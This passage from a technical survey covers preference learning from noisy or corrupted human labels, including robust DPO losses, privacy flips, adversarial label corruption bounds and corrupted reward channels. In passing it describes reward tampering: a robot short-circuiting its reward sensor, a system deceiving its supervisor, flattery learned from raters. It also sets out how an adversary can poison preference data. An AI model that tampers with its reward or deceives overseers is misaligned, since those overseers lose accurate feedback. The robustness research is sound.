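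In a test with handwritten digits, Nishimori and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 pairs of images to score larger digits higher. With 40% flips, it ranked 69% of new pairs correctly using the sigmoid loss and 58% using the logistic loss, compared with 91% and 90% without added flips. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. Another language model preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses at these rates:

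| Loss | No added flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beat ordinary DPO by 5.2 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, but it was already 3 points ahead with no added flips. Resistance to the added flips therefore explains only part of its advantage.

### Peer loss

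*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) shows how to modify any loss so that it can be used without knowing the flip rates. The modified loss, called peer loss, is the loss on each example minus the loss of a prediction on a second random example, measured against the label of a third. Since that prediction and label are unrelated, the subtracted term offsets agreement that arises by chance. Let e₊ and e₋ be the flip rates for positive and negative labels. The average peer loss on noisy labels is (1 − e₊ − e₋) times the average on clean labels, so both have their minimum in the same place if the two rates sum to less than 1.

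Peer loss can be used without knowing the flip rates, but it requires them to be the same on every item. To guarantee the most accurate classifier, it also requires positive and negative labels to be equally common, as they are for preference pairs in random order. For such pairs, the peer loss averages to [ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z)]/2, which is a symmetric loss. For the logistic loss this equals −z/2, which, like the de-biased loss, can fall without limit as the gap grows. When Nishimori and colleagues tested a loss of this linear form on the digits, it ranked only 78% of pairs correctly without added flips and 62% with 40% flips.

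Class imbalance is a bigger problem when raters judge single responses as harmful or harmless. If 90% of responses are harmless, Liu and Guo's bound allows the classifier's error rate to exceed the best possible one by up to 80 percentage points. A suitable weight on the subtracted term restores the guarantee, but this weight depends on the unknown flip rates. Liu and Guo tune it on held-out noisy labels, with mixed results. On Splice, one of their small benchmark datasets, with balanced labels and 40% flips, peer loss reached 82% accuracy and the de-biased loss 75%, even though they gave the de-biased loss the true rates. On Image, with unbalanced labels and flip rates of 20% and 40%, the de-biased loss reached 76% and peer loss 67%.

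### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, assume that the correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. Flips are then outliers, and a loss can ignore them. Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces DPO's logistic loss with

−(1 + s)·P^s + s·P^(1+s)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and s is a positive setting, 2 by default. The weight on a label is proportional to P^s·(1 − P)², which goes to zero as the label becomes less probable. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO, robust DPO and three other variants lack this property. The sigmoid loss, which they did not examine, has it too.

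At the default setting, s = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss is 2P³ − 3P². Adding the loss on the reversed label, 2(1 − P)³ − 3(1 − P)², always gives −1, so the loss is symmetric and preserves rankings under random flips at any rate below one half, even if flipped labels are not outliers. The table shows the weights on a label when the current estimate puts the better response 2 or 5 units ahead.

| Loss | Correct label, gap 2 | Flipped label, gap 2 | Correct label, gap 5 | Flipped label, gap 5 |
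|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Peer loss with logistic loss, on average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hölder-DPO, s = 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The outlier assumption matters for the method's other purpose, estimating the flip rate and finding the flipped labels. The assumption is plausible when one response is far better, because genuine votes for the worse one are then very rare. If raters split 70–30, 30% of genuine votes go to the worse response, so a flipped label looks much like ordinary disagreement.

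The experiments are consistent with this. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped labels in a set of dialogues in which GPT-4 had replaced the low-quality responses, the estimated rates were nearly exact. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, the estimates were accurate up to 20% flips and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% with s = 2, 41% with s = 6 and 44% with s = 8. An analyst who does not know the true rate cannot tell which value of s to trust, so the estimate of about 25% for HH-RLHF is uncertain. Removing the labels that the method flagged in HH-RLHF still improved later training with every loss that Fujisawa and colleagues tried.

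### Training without a correction

Ordinary training also preserves rankings if the labels are unlimited and the reward model is flexible enough. The model learns the reward gap that matches the recorded share, which has the right sign but is too small. Im and Li analyse what happens with a limited number of labels and training steps. Their results cover DPO and two related methods, IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss.

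The analysis represents each question by a vector from the model's last hidden layer and assumes that these vectors form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. Early training moves the weights along the difference between the average vectors of the two labelled groups. On average, random flips at rate η multiply this difference by 1 − 2η without changing its direction, but they do not shrink the sampling error. The number of labels needed therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², as it does for the de-biased loss.

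If the clusters are tight and far apart, the trained model misranks only a tiny share of new pairs, as long as the flip rate stays below one half by a margin of order √(log N/N), where N is the number of labels. As the flip rate nears one half, the error rate rises roughly linearly towards one half. The theorem's constants are too large for practical use, since even in the most favourable case it applies only with more than 10 million labels. It is better read as a description of how errors grow.

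The same analysis covers uncertain judgement, in which a label is more likely to be wrong when the reward gap is small. Im and Li convert the degree of uncertainty into an upper limit on the average flip rate. The earlier bound then holds with a small correction that shrinks as the vectors get longer. Uncertainty does relatively little damage because the wrong labels are mostly near the boundary between the clusters.

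Im and Li tested these predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on short answers to statements about a model's own behaviour, with some labels flipped. For statements about removing safety precautions, the cluster centres were 5 units apart and accuracy began to fall at a low flip rate. For another behaviour, they were 18 units apart and accuracy held up to a higher flip rate. Robustness to the same flips also depended on the model. The instruction-tuned version separated the clusters more widely and was more robust, while a smaller model did worse on both measures.

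Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when rates differ between samples. This is too optimistic if the rate depends on the content. For example, an average of 20% could mean that 60% of labels are flipped on one third of the questions and none on the rest. The recorded majority would then be wrong on that third.

### When flip rates differ between items

Even if every item has a flip rate below one half, the overall verdict can be wrong. Suppose an evaluator compares model X with a rival on many questions. X is truly better on 60% of them, but its advantage is hard to see, and 45% of the labels flip. On the other 40%, X is plainly worse and no labels flip. If raters would otherwise always choose the better response, X's observed win rate is

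0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0 = 33%

X's true win rate is 60%, and the majority is right on every question, yet the rival appears to win two thirds of the time. Flips multiply each question's margin by 1 − 2η, where η is that question's flip rate, so the questions where X is better count a tenth as much as the others. If the flip rates were equal, all margins would shrink by the same factor and X would stay ahead.

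An evaluator could take the majority vote on each question first and then count the questions that X wins. This gives the correct 60%, but where 45% of labels flip, a question needs about 270 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair.

A reward model can make the same mistake if it cannot distinguish the two groups of questions. If X's answers are more detailed than its rival's, for example, the reward model may learn to penalize detail on every question. A symmetric loss does not prevent this, because it too gives each item a weight of 1 − 2η. Nishimori and colleagues list item-dependent noise as a limitation of their theory and expect more errors when two responses are similar. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes such noise as typical of preference data, with more disagreement on complex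 or ambiguous questions.

Correcting noise that varies by item requires information about individual items. *CleanRM* (2026) uses the de-biased loss with a separate pair of flip rates for each item, estimated using a few clean labels. The correction is unbiased only if those rates are right. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that existing denoising algorithms have difficulty detecting this kind of noise in simulated control tasks.

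### Uses that need rankings and uses that need margins

When a system generates several responses to a question and returns the one with the highest reward, it is enough for the reward to rank those responses correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that any transformation of the reward that keeps the order leads to the same choice. An unknown flip rate is harmless here if there are enough labels to learn the order.

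Comparing whole models requires stronger assumptions about the noise than comparing individual answers. Public chatbot arenas ask users to compare two models' answers, then combine votes on many questions into one score per model. Sun and colleagues contrast this with reward modelling because an arena estimates the scores themselves. A single unknown flip rate preserves the order of two models' average win rates but not the size of the difference. If flip rates vary between questions, the order can also be wrong.

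Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, because it weighs reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ordinary training on flipped labels shrinks these gaps, so the trained model changes less than it should, as if the penalty were stronger. Weakening the penalty cannot fully correct this, because larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion. At 20% flips, a gap of 0.85 loses 42% of its size and a gap of 3 loses 59%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks perfectly can make learning very slow if its rewards for the responses of the model being trained differ too little.

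## Guarantees when only the amount of corruption is bounded

The methods in the previous section work without a known flip rate, but they still need the flips to be random. A weaker assumption is that at most a fraction α of the labels is wrong, in any pattern. This covers careless raters, sabotage and software faults, but the error no longer goes to zero as the number of labels grows.

### Two models of corruption

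In Huber corruption, a standard model from robust statistics, each label comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − α and from an arbitrary unknown source with probability α. The arbitrary source may always favour the same response or behave differently on each pair, but which labels come from it is random and does not depend on the true answer. The earlier example with 1,000 raters used this kind of contaminated sampling.

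*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* uses a stronger corruption model than Huber's, in which an adversary inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to αn of the n labels. The difference matters most for rare topics. Suppose 5% of the pairs concern drug doses and α is 5%. Huber corruption affects about 5% of the labels on those pairs, but an adversary who inspects the data can concentrate its changes there and replace every label.

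### Why more labels do not remove the error

Suppose raters compare two responses, A and B, with α = 5%, and that with unlimited labels 52.5% of the recorded votes favour A. If the arbitrary source always votes for A, the true share is 50%, because 0.95 × 50% + 5% = 52.5%. If it always votes for B, the true share is 55.3%, because 0.95 × 55.3% = 52.5%. The labels are the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 2.6 percentage points in one of them. In general, the unavoidable error under Huber corruption is α/(2(1 − α)). For an adversary who inspects the labels, it is α, or 5 points here, because they can change a true share of either 47.5% or 57.5% to 52.5%.

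With designed flips, collecting more labels reduces the error. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels and 20% flips, the standard error was also about 2.6 points. With 100,000 labels it falls to 0.26 points, while the error from corruption stays at 2.6. A developer with a large dataset therefore gains more from preventing corruption than from buying more labels.

### Corruption before and after the designed flips

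A dataset can contain both kinds of noise, and their order matters. If the corruption comes before the designed flips, the error in an estimated average is of order

c/√n + α

where c = 1/(1 − 2η) is the noise factor. If the corruption comes afterwards, the error is of order

c/√n + cα

*Locally Private and Robust Multi-Armed Bandits* established tight bounds on the error for both orders. It studied systems that repeatedly choose among options and observe only the reward for the option they choose.

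The difference follows from the inversion formula. Let p be the true share of votes for A and b the share of the arbitrary source's votes that go to A. If the corruption comes first, the flips act on a share of (1 − α)p + αb. The inversion formula removes the flips exactly and returns this share, which differs from p by α(b − p). If the flips come first, they turn p into q = η + (1 − 2η)p, and the corruption then changes q by α(b − q). The inversion formula undoes the flips by dividing by 1 − 2η, which also multiplies the change from the corruption by c, so the final error is cα(b − q).

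The table shows the corrected share from unlimited labels when the true share is 70% and α is 5%. Each range runs from the result when the arbitrary source always votes for B to the result when it always votes for A.

| Flip rate η | Noise factor c | cα | Corruption before the flips | Corruption after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.67 | 8.3% | 66.5% to 71.5% | 64.8% to 73.2% |
| 40% | 5 | 25% | 66.5% to 71.5% | 56.5% to 81.5% |
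| 45% | 10 | 50% | 66.5% to 71.5% | 44% to 94% |

Corruption before the flips has the same effect at every flip rate, but corruption after the flips does more damage as privacy becomes stronger. At a flip rate of 45%, it can reverse a 70% majority. At 47.5%, the rate that protects ten labels given by one rater with a total ε of 1, cα reaches 100% and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the intuition. Local privacy makes each recorded answer almost independent of what the rater thinks, so even a large shift in opinion changes the records only slightly. Someone who alters the records slightly can therefore imitate a large shift in opinion.

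### Which errors come first

A rater's own mistake, such as picking the wrong response when tired, comes before the random flip. The privacy program treats that answer like any other, and the mistake contributes α to the error. Tampering with stored labels, or a fault in the software that records them, comes after the flip and contributes cα. A malicious rater can also contribute cα, because under local privacy the flip may take place on the rater's own device, and a rater who bypasses the program can send any label.

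*On robustness and local differential privacy* (2022) shows that suitably chosen private procedures are also optimal under Huber corruption, for tasks such as estimating a mean or a median. This result is consistent with *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, despite the apparent conflict, because it concerns corruption of the raw data before the privacy step, while the attacks affect the privatized messages.

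Central privacy avoids the multiplication by c. Its noise is added only during training, so labels can be corrupted only before that. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, find that the errors from privacy and corruption then add up. A developer who fears tampering has to weigh this advantage against the trust that central privacy requires from raters.

### From an average to a trained model

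Three papers extend these results to models trained on preference labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* considers the adversary who inspects the data and proves that, for both RLHF and DPO, corruption adds a loss of order √α if it comes before the flips and c√α if it comes after. Zhou and colleagues study Huber corruption with general policy classes and prove bounds of order √α and √(cα). Weng and colleagues then show that the same algorithm achieves bounds of order α and cα. At α = 1%, √α is 10%, so the earlier bound for corruption before the flips was ten times as large. Existing lower bounds for simpler problems show that the new bounds are the best possible, apart from the factors for coverage and the range of rewards.

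The algorithm codes each label z as +1 or −1, multiplies it by c to correct for the flips, and minimizes the squared loss (2P − 1 − cz)², where P is the model's predicted probability that the response coded +1 wins. This loss is bounded, which limits the influence of any one label. The logarithmic loss used in ordinary training has no upper limit, so a single corrupted label can add a very large loss if the model gives it a probability near zero. Weng and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic loss has a comparable guarantee. Their squared loss depends on c but not on α or the order of the two kinds of noise, so a developer can use it without knowing either. The developer still needs a value for α to estimate how large the remaining error might be.

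A term of order √α is sometimes unavoidable when the adversary can inspect the data. Suppose that only the 5% of pairs in the dataset that concern drug doses show whether raters want a response to state a dose. An adversary with a budget of 5% can replace all the labels on these pairs with coin tosses. If stating a dose either raises or lowers the reward by 1, it is then impossible to tell which from the labels, and any estimate is wrong by at least 1 in one of the two cases. The root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the whole dataset is then at least √0.05, or 0.22. Huber corruption cannot do this, because about 95% of the labels on those pairs remain uncorrupted.

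Better coverage limits what such an adversary can do. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* proves that the corruption term is of order α/ξ instead of √α if the labelled pairs differ substantially in every direction of the feature space. Here ξ measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction. In the dose example, ξ is at most about 5%, so α/ξ is at least 1 and the bound is useless. If half of the pairs were informative about doses, α/ξ would be about 0.1.

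Poor coverage also has a more lasting effect here than with designed flips, where a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. In Weng and colleagues' bounds, the coverage factor multiplies the corruption term as well, and extra labels from the same source do not reduce that term.

### Learning round by round with up to C reversed labels

A developer can also collect labels during training. In each round, the system receives a question and shows two responses, and a rater picks the better one. Theorists call this problem a contextual dueling bandit. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider an adversary who can reverse at most C labels in T rounds and who sees both responses and the true label before each decision. They measure regret by adding up how far both responses in each round fall short of the best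 available one.

If C is known and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, their algorithm has a regret of at most the order of

d√T/γ + dC/γ

up to logarithmic factors, where γ is again the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. The first term is the cost of learning from clean labels, and the second is the cost of the reversed ones. If C is at most √T, corruption does not change the order of the regret. In a million rounds, that allows 1,000 reversed labels, or 0.1%. If the adversary reverses a fixed share α of the labels instead, the second term grows in proportion to T, and the average regret per round levels off at a multiple of α.

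The algorithm limits the influence of labels on unusual comparisons. When few earlier comparisons share the features of a new one, its label can change the estimate a lot, which makes it an attractive target. Di and colleagues give each label a weight of min(1, a/u), where u measures how unusual the comparison is and a is a chosen cap. A label's influence is roughly its weight times u, so each reversed label contributes at most a, and all of them together at most aC. Setting a in proportion to √d/C keeps this total at or below the order of magnitude of ordinary random error.

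He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, had used this weighting for numerical rewards. Some earlier algorithms for that problem had a corruption term of order dC√T instead of dC. With 10,000 rounds and C = 100, √T + C is 200, while C√T is 10,000. That equals the number of rounds, so the older bound is no better than assuming a loss in every round.

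Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (d√T + dC)/γ, which matches their guarantee. The proof's worst case is a curve with a slope of γ even when two responses are equally good. The logistic curve is much steeper there, and a second algorithm uses this to remove 1/γ from the term that grows with √T. The 1/γ factor remains in the corruption term because the adversary can wait for comparisons in which one response is far better and the curve is almost flat.

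### When C is unknown

The cap a depends on C, which a developer rarely knows. Di and colleagues replace C with a tolerance C̄, chosen in advance. If C is no larger than C̄, the regret is of order d√T/γ + dC̄/γ, and the second term stays in the bound even if every label is correct. If C exceeds C̄, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret grows no faster than the number of rounds. A tolerance of √T is a natural choice because the bound then has the same order as it would without corruption.

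No algorithm that is nearly optimal on clean labels can tolerate much more corruption. He et al. prove that if an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most R, an adversary with a corruption budget of order R/d can make its regret grow linearly with the number of rounds.

An example with two responses shows why. Suppose A is better than B by a reward gap of 0.85, so that raters prefer A 70% of the time. Comparing A with B adds 0.85 to the total regret. Showing A twice adds none, but the label then contains no information about B. If an algorithm's total regret over a million clean rounds is at most 850 on average, it can show B in at most about 1,000 of those rounds on average.

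Now suppose that B is the better response by the same gap, so only 30% of true labels favour A. An adversary who reverses four out of every seven labels favouring B raises A's recorded share to 30% + 40% = 70%. The algorithm receives the same kind of labels as before, so it again shows B in about 1,000 rounds, and the adversary has to reverse only about 400 labels. In each of the other 999,000 rounds, the algorithm shows A twice, which adds 1.7 to the regret. The total regret is about 1.7 million.

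Testing B more often makes an algorithm more robust to corruption, but the tests add regret if B really is worse. Comparing the two in 30,000 rounds would raise the number of reversals needed to about 12,000 and the regret on clean data to 25,500.

The attack requires no malicious planning. If raters share a prejudice against B's style, they produce the wrong labels in exactly the rounds where B appears. A small total number of errors therefore gives little assurance when the system decides which comparisons people see. In the example, the reversed labels are 0.04% of all labels but 40% of the informative ones.

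The argument depends on the adversary seeing which responses the algorithm has chosen. For adversaries who must commit before seeing them, Di and colleagues point to an existing method that converts an algorithm for known C into one for unknown C. The attack is also impossible under Huber corruption, because each comparison of A with B has only a probability α of being corrupted, and at α = 5% nobody can reverse 40% of those labels. This is why Weng and colleagues can prove an online guarantee with the same corruption terms, α and cα, as for a fixed dataset. Their proof holds even if the arbitrary source adapts to earlier rounds.

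In some problems, an algorithm can cope with an unknown C even when the adversary sees its choices. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (Zuo, 2023) considers a learner who guesses a number, such as the best drug dose for a patient, and is told only whether the guess was too high or too low. An adversary may reverse C of these signals. When a single feature describes each patient, the learner can keep its total error to at most order C·log T without estimating C in advance.

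Zuo's algorithm divides patients into groups and keeps a range of plausible doses for each. When it splits a group in two, it tests both ends of the inherited range, and if a signal contradicts the range, it restarts the search for that group. The tests may be corrupted too, but each reversed signal causes only limited extra searching. Clean signals contain no random error, and a guess that is too high or too low produces a signal pointing towards the right answer, so an adversary must keep reversing signals to keep the learner wrong. By contrast, in the example with A and B, showing A twice produces no evidence that B is better, so the adversary can stop corrupting the feedback.

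For most preference learning, the developer still has to choose a limit on the amount of corruption. *Robust and differentially private stochastic linear bandits* (2023), which combines local privacy with corrupted numerical rewards, also requires an upper bound on the probability of corruption and acknowledges that this may be hard to estimate in practice.

### Offline RLHF with corrupted comparisons

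The results above for fixed datasets assume that only the labels are wrong. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), also allows an attacker to alter the responses. They call their assumption Huber contamination, but it matches the stronger model because the attacker inspects the data and chooses which comparisons to change, up to a fraction α of them. Their theory covers tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot, in which raters compare whole sequences of actions.

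The method fits the reward model by trimmed likelihood. After an initial fit, it sets aside the fraction α of comparisons that are least likely under the model, refits to the rest, and repeats these steps until the improvement is negligible. If the features may also be corrupted, it first filters out suspicious ones. After fitting the reward model, it builds a set of rewards consistent with the data and searches for the policy with the best worst-case result over that set, using a reinforcement-learning method that also tolerates corruption.

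Trimming requires a value for α and adds error even when the labels are clean. If 70% of raters prefer A and the method discards the least likely 5% of votes, it discards only votes for B. The fitted share for A becomes 70/95, or 73.7%. This 3.7-point error is of order α, comparable to the error that 5% corruption can cause anyway.

The guarantee depends strongly on coverage. The table shows how the loss varies with α when there are enough data to ignore sampling error. It omits constants and the factors for the number of steps and features, so the entries show only how quickly the loss falls as α decreases.

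| Coverage assumption | Dependence on α | α = 1% | α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space | α·e^√(ln(1/α)) | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| A limit on how far the target policy's average features lie outside the data | √α | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Comparisons vary in the directions that matter for the target policy | α^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With the α^(1/4) dependence, halving the loss requires reducing corruption by a factor of 16. The slow rate comes partly from the method, which must estimate a direction of improvement from the outputs of another algorithm. When only the labels are corrupted, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* obtains a √α dependence under the same kind of coverage with a simpler algorithm.

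That paper also reports an error in an earlier proof by Mandal and colleagues, which omitted the factor 1/γ from the bound for uniform coverage. Their 2026 version contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the features. As with designed flips, the guarantee can therefore be very weak when some responses are much better than others.

### Errors that affect only a few labels

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate error term δ for each label to the reward gap h in the Bradley-Terry formula, where h is the gap in favour of the response marked as better. The error term is zero for a sound label but can take any value up to a fixed limit for a corrupted one, so it can make a wrong answer very likely. Training fits the rewards and all the error terms together, and a penalty of λ|δ| on each label keeps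 most of the error terms at zero.

For given rewards, the best δ is max(ln(1/λ − 1) − h, 0). If the rewards already favor the labeled response strongly enough, δ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Otherwise δ raises the margin to ln(1/λ − 1), so a suspicious label still counts, but with a weight of exactly λ. Suppose λ = 0.3 and the current estimate again puts the better response 2 units ahead. A correct label keeps its ordinary weight of 0.12, while the weight on a reversed label falls from 0.88 to 0.30.

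Suppose that s of the n labels are corrupted and the model has k separate rewards to learn. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the reward gaps is at most of order (s + k)/n. If s is no larger than k, the bound is of the same order as with clean labels.

However, the theorem does not show that the error terms help. It sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss that averages over n labels, which corresponds to λ = 1 for each label. At that value, increasing δ always raises the penalty by more than it lowers the rest of the loss. Every fitted δ is therefore zero, and the method reduces to ordinary training with bounded rewards. Evidence that a smaller λ helps has to come from experiments or a different proof.

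The bound goes to zero only if s grows more slowly than n. For example, s could be 100 in a dataset of 10,000 labels and 1,000 in a dataset of a million. This might describe a single incident of sabotage whose effect later data dilute. But raters who are careless in the ordinary way keep making mistakes at the same rate, so s/n stays at α and the bound on the typical error levels off at order √α.

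## What cannot be learned without assumptions about the rater

All the guarantees so far assume some link between the labels and the truth, such as a flip rate below one half or a limit on the share of wrong labels. Without such an assumption, even the simplest comparison is ambiguous, because labels alone cannot show whether raters are right more often than wrong. Suppose one of two responses, A and B, is better, all disagreement comes from mistakes, and 80% of labels favour A. These labels are consistent with A being better and raters being right 80% of the time, but also with B being better and raters being right 20% of the time.

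Collecting labels on more questions does not by itself reveal which answers are true. If the error rate η is the same on every question, the analyst can reverse all the true answers, replace η with 1 − η, and predict the same labels. One question with a known answer then determines the answers to all the others. If error rates differ between topics, the analyst can make this reversal separately in each topic. Labels on ten topics therefore fit 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of answers, and the analyst needs a known answer in every topic. Error rates above one half are plausible where a false answer is more familiar or more fluent than the true one.

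### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version of this result for systems that learn from numerical rewards. The system moves between situations, called states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The reward it observes may differ from the true one, and the error may depend on the state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. A system can also receive corrupt rewards from a supervisor it has deceived.

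The theorem applies when any true rewards and any pattern of corruption are possible. A method's worst-case regret is the most true reward it could lose relative to the best policy. Under the theorem, every method's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible method.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The system therefore behaves identically in both worlds. Its two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, and to t over t steps. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the system's regrets in the two worlds add up to

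M + (t − m) − t = M − m

At least one of the two regrets must be (M − m)/2 or more. The worst policy in the original world has regret M − m. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

To see what the factor of one half means, suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes. One activity has a true reward of 1 per step and the other 0, but the robot cannot tell which. If it spends x steps in the shower, it loses 100 − x if showering is the rewarded activity and x if baking is. The worst policy can lose 100, and no policy can guarantee a loss below 50. Tossing a coin at each step ignores the observed rewards and also loses 50 on average, so observing them does not improve the guarantee.

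The loss can be greater than one half when there are more options. Suppose that one of ten activities is good and that all ten produce the same observed reward. Any policy spends at most a tenth of its time on at least one activity. If that activity is the good one, the policy loses at least 90% of the possible reward.

### Why a limit on corruption may not be enough

Everitt and colleagues then add assumptions that should make the problem easier. At most q states are corrupt, at least half of all states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, and the system can reach any state and stay there. The system is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability for each possible world and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. It treats an observed reward as evidence about the true reward and tries to maximize only the true reward.

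Even this system can do almost as badly as possible when only two states are corrupt. Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the system settles on the state with observed reward 1. It would observe the same rewards if that state had a true reward of 0.1 and the state with observed reward 0.1 had a true reward of 1. The system would then lose 0.9 at every step and never receive evidence of its mistake. With n states arranged this way, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n.

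This is a worst-case result. On average, a Bayesian system with accurate initial probabilities does as well as any system can. If two states out of a thousand were corrupt at random, its preferred state would rarely be one of them. But corruption that inflates rewards makes the corrupt states look like the best ones. The limits on corruption in the previous section have the same weakness if the wrong labels fall mostly on the responses that look best.

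### Remedies for corrupt rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it may never receive feedback that contradicts an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the system learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

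They prove that the system can learn all the true rewards, and that its average regret goes to zero, if it can reach all the states it needs and each state is assessed either from a state known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q assessments are wrong, so the majority is right.

A developer could apply this to preference labels by having experts with enough time and tools check some responses, or by using separate groups of raters. If at most two groups are unreliable, five groups are enough. But the proof assumes errors depend on where an assessment comes from and not on what it is about. Everitt and colleagues find this natural for faulty sensors but suggest different assumptions for irrational people and mistaken evaluations. If raters share an error, they violate the proof's assumption, however many groups there are.

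Where such feedback is unavailable, they suggest quantilization, which means choosing at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold instead of always taking the highest. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and the threshold is 0.968. Good states are assumed to be common enough that at least about 32 pass. The chance of picking the corrupt one is then at most about 3%, and any other choice has a true reward of at least 0.968, so the average regret is at most about 0.06. With the best threshold for each case, this limit is 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

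The simple guarantee requires that good states be common and that the system can stay in the state it picks. A more general version drops these conditions but may give a much weaker bound. The system must also choose among different sources of reward. If 99 actions lead to the same corrupt state and one leads to a good state, choosing an action at random nearly always leads to the corrupt one. Similarly, sampling from 100 highly rated responses would give little protection if the same error had raised all their ratings.

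### Separating preferences from irrationality

Everitt and colleagues take the true reward as given and ask whether a system can recover it from corrupt observations. When the feedback comes from a person, the analyst also has to decide which parts of the person's behaviour are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would produce the same behaviour.

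For example, suppose a rater often chooses flattering answers over accurate ones. The same choices fit all of these descriptions:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Aims for accurate answers but is swayed by flattery |
| Flattery | Chooses what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| Inaccuracy | Aims for the opposite of what they want and is swayed by flattery |

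A developer who accepts the first description should correct for flattery, while one who accepts the second should train the model to flatter.

Choosing the simplest description cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any compatible pair can generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The "fixed habit" pair is almost as simple as the behaviour, because it consists of the behaviour and a reward of zero, and so is a pair in which the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do. Reversing both the planner and the reward function, as in the last row of the table, adds only a few symbols to the program, so the reversed pair is almost as simple as the original.

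These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable description would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. A preference for simplicity favours the wrong descriptions if the conjecture is right, and still does not identify the right one if it is wrong.

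Evidence about how a person thinks could help show what they want. In one example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and decides to call. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing confidently. Perhaps she wants to win money and is relying on the odds, or perhaps she wants Bob to win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer who could see that she was calculating card probabilities would conclude that she wants money. But seeing this requires a further assumption about what the processes in her brain represent.

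### Weak assumptions and known goals

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgements often agree. Behaviour alone cannot justify these judgements, so people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them will be enough to learn preferences.

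One possible assumption is that raters choose the answer they prefer more often than not. This rules out a rater who wants inaccurate answers but usually chooses accurate ones, though critics could reasonably say that nobody took such a rater seriously. It is harder to distinguish a rater who wants accuracy but is swayed by flattery from one who simply likes flattery. Both are ordinary people. If a rater wants accuracy but is strongly biased, assuming that raters are nearly rational tends to favour the wrong conclusion, that this rater likes flattery.

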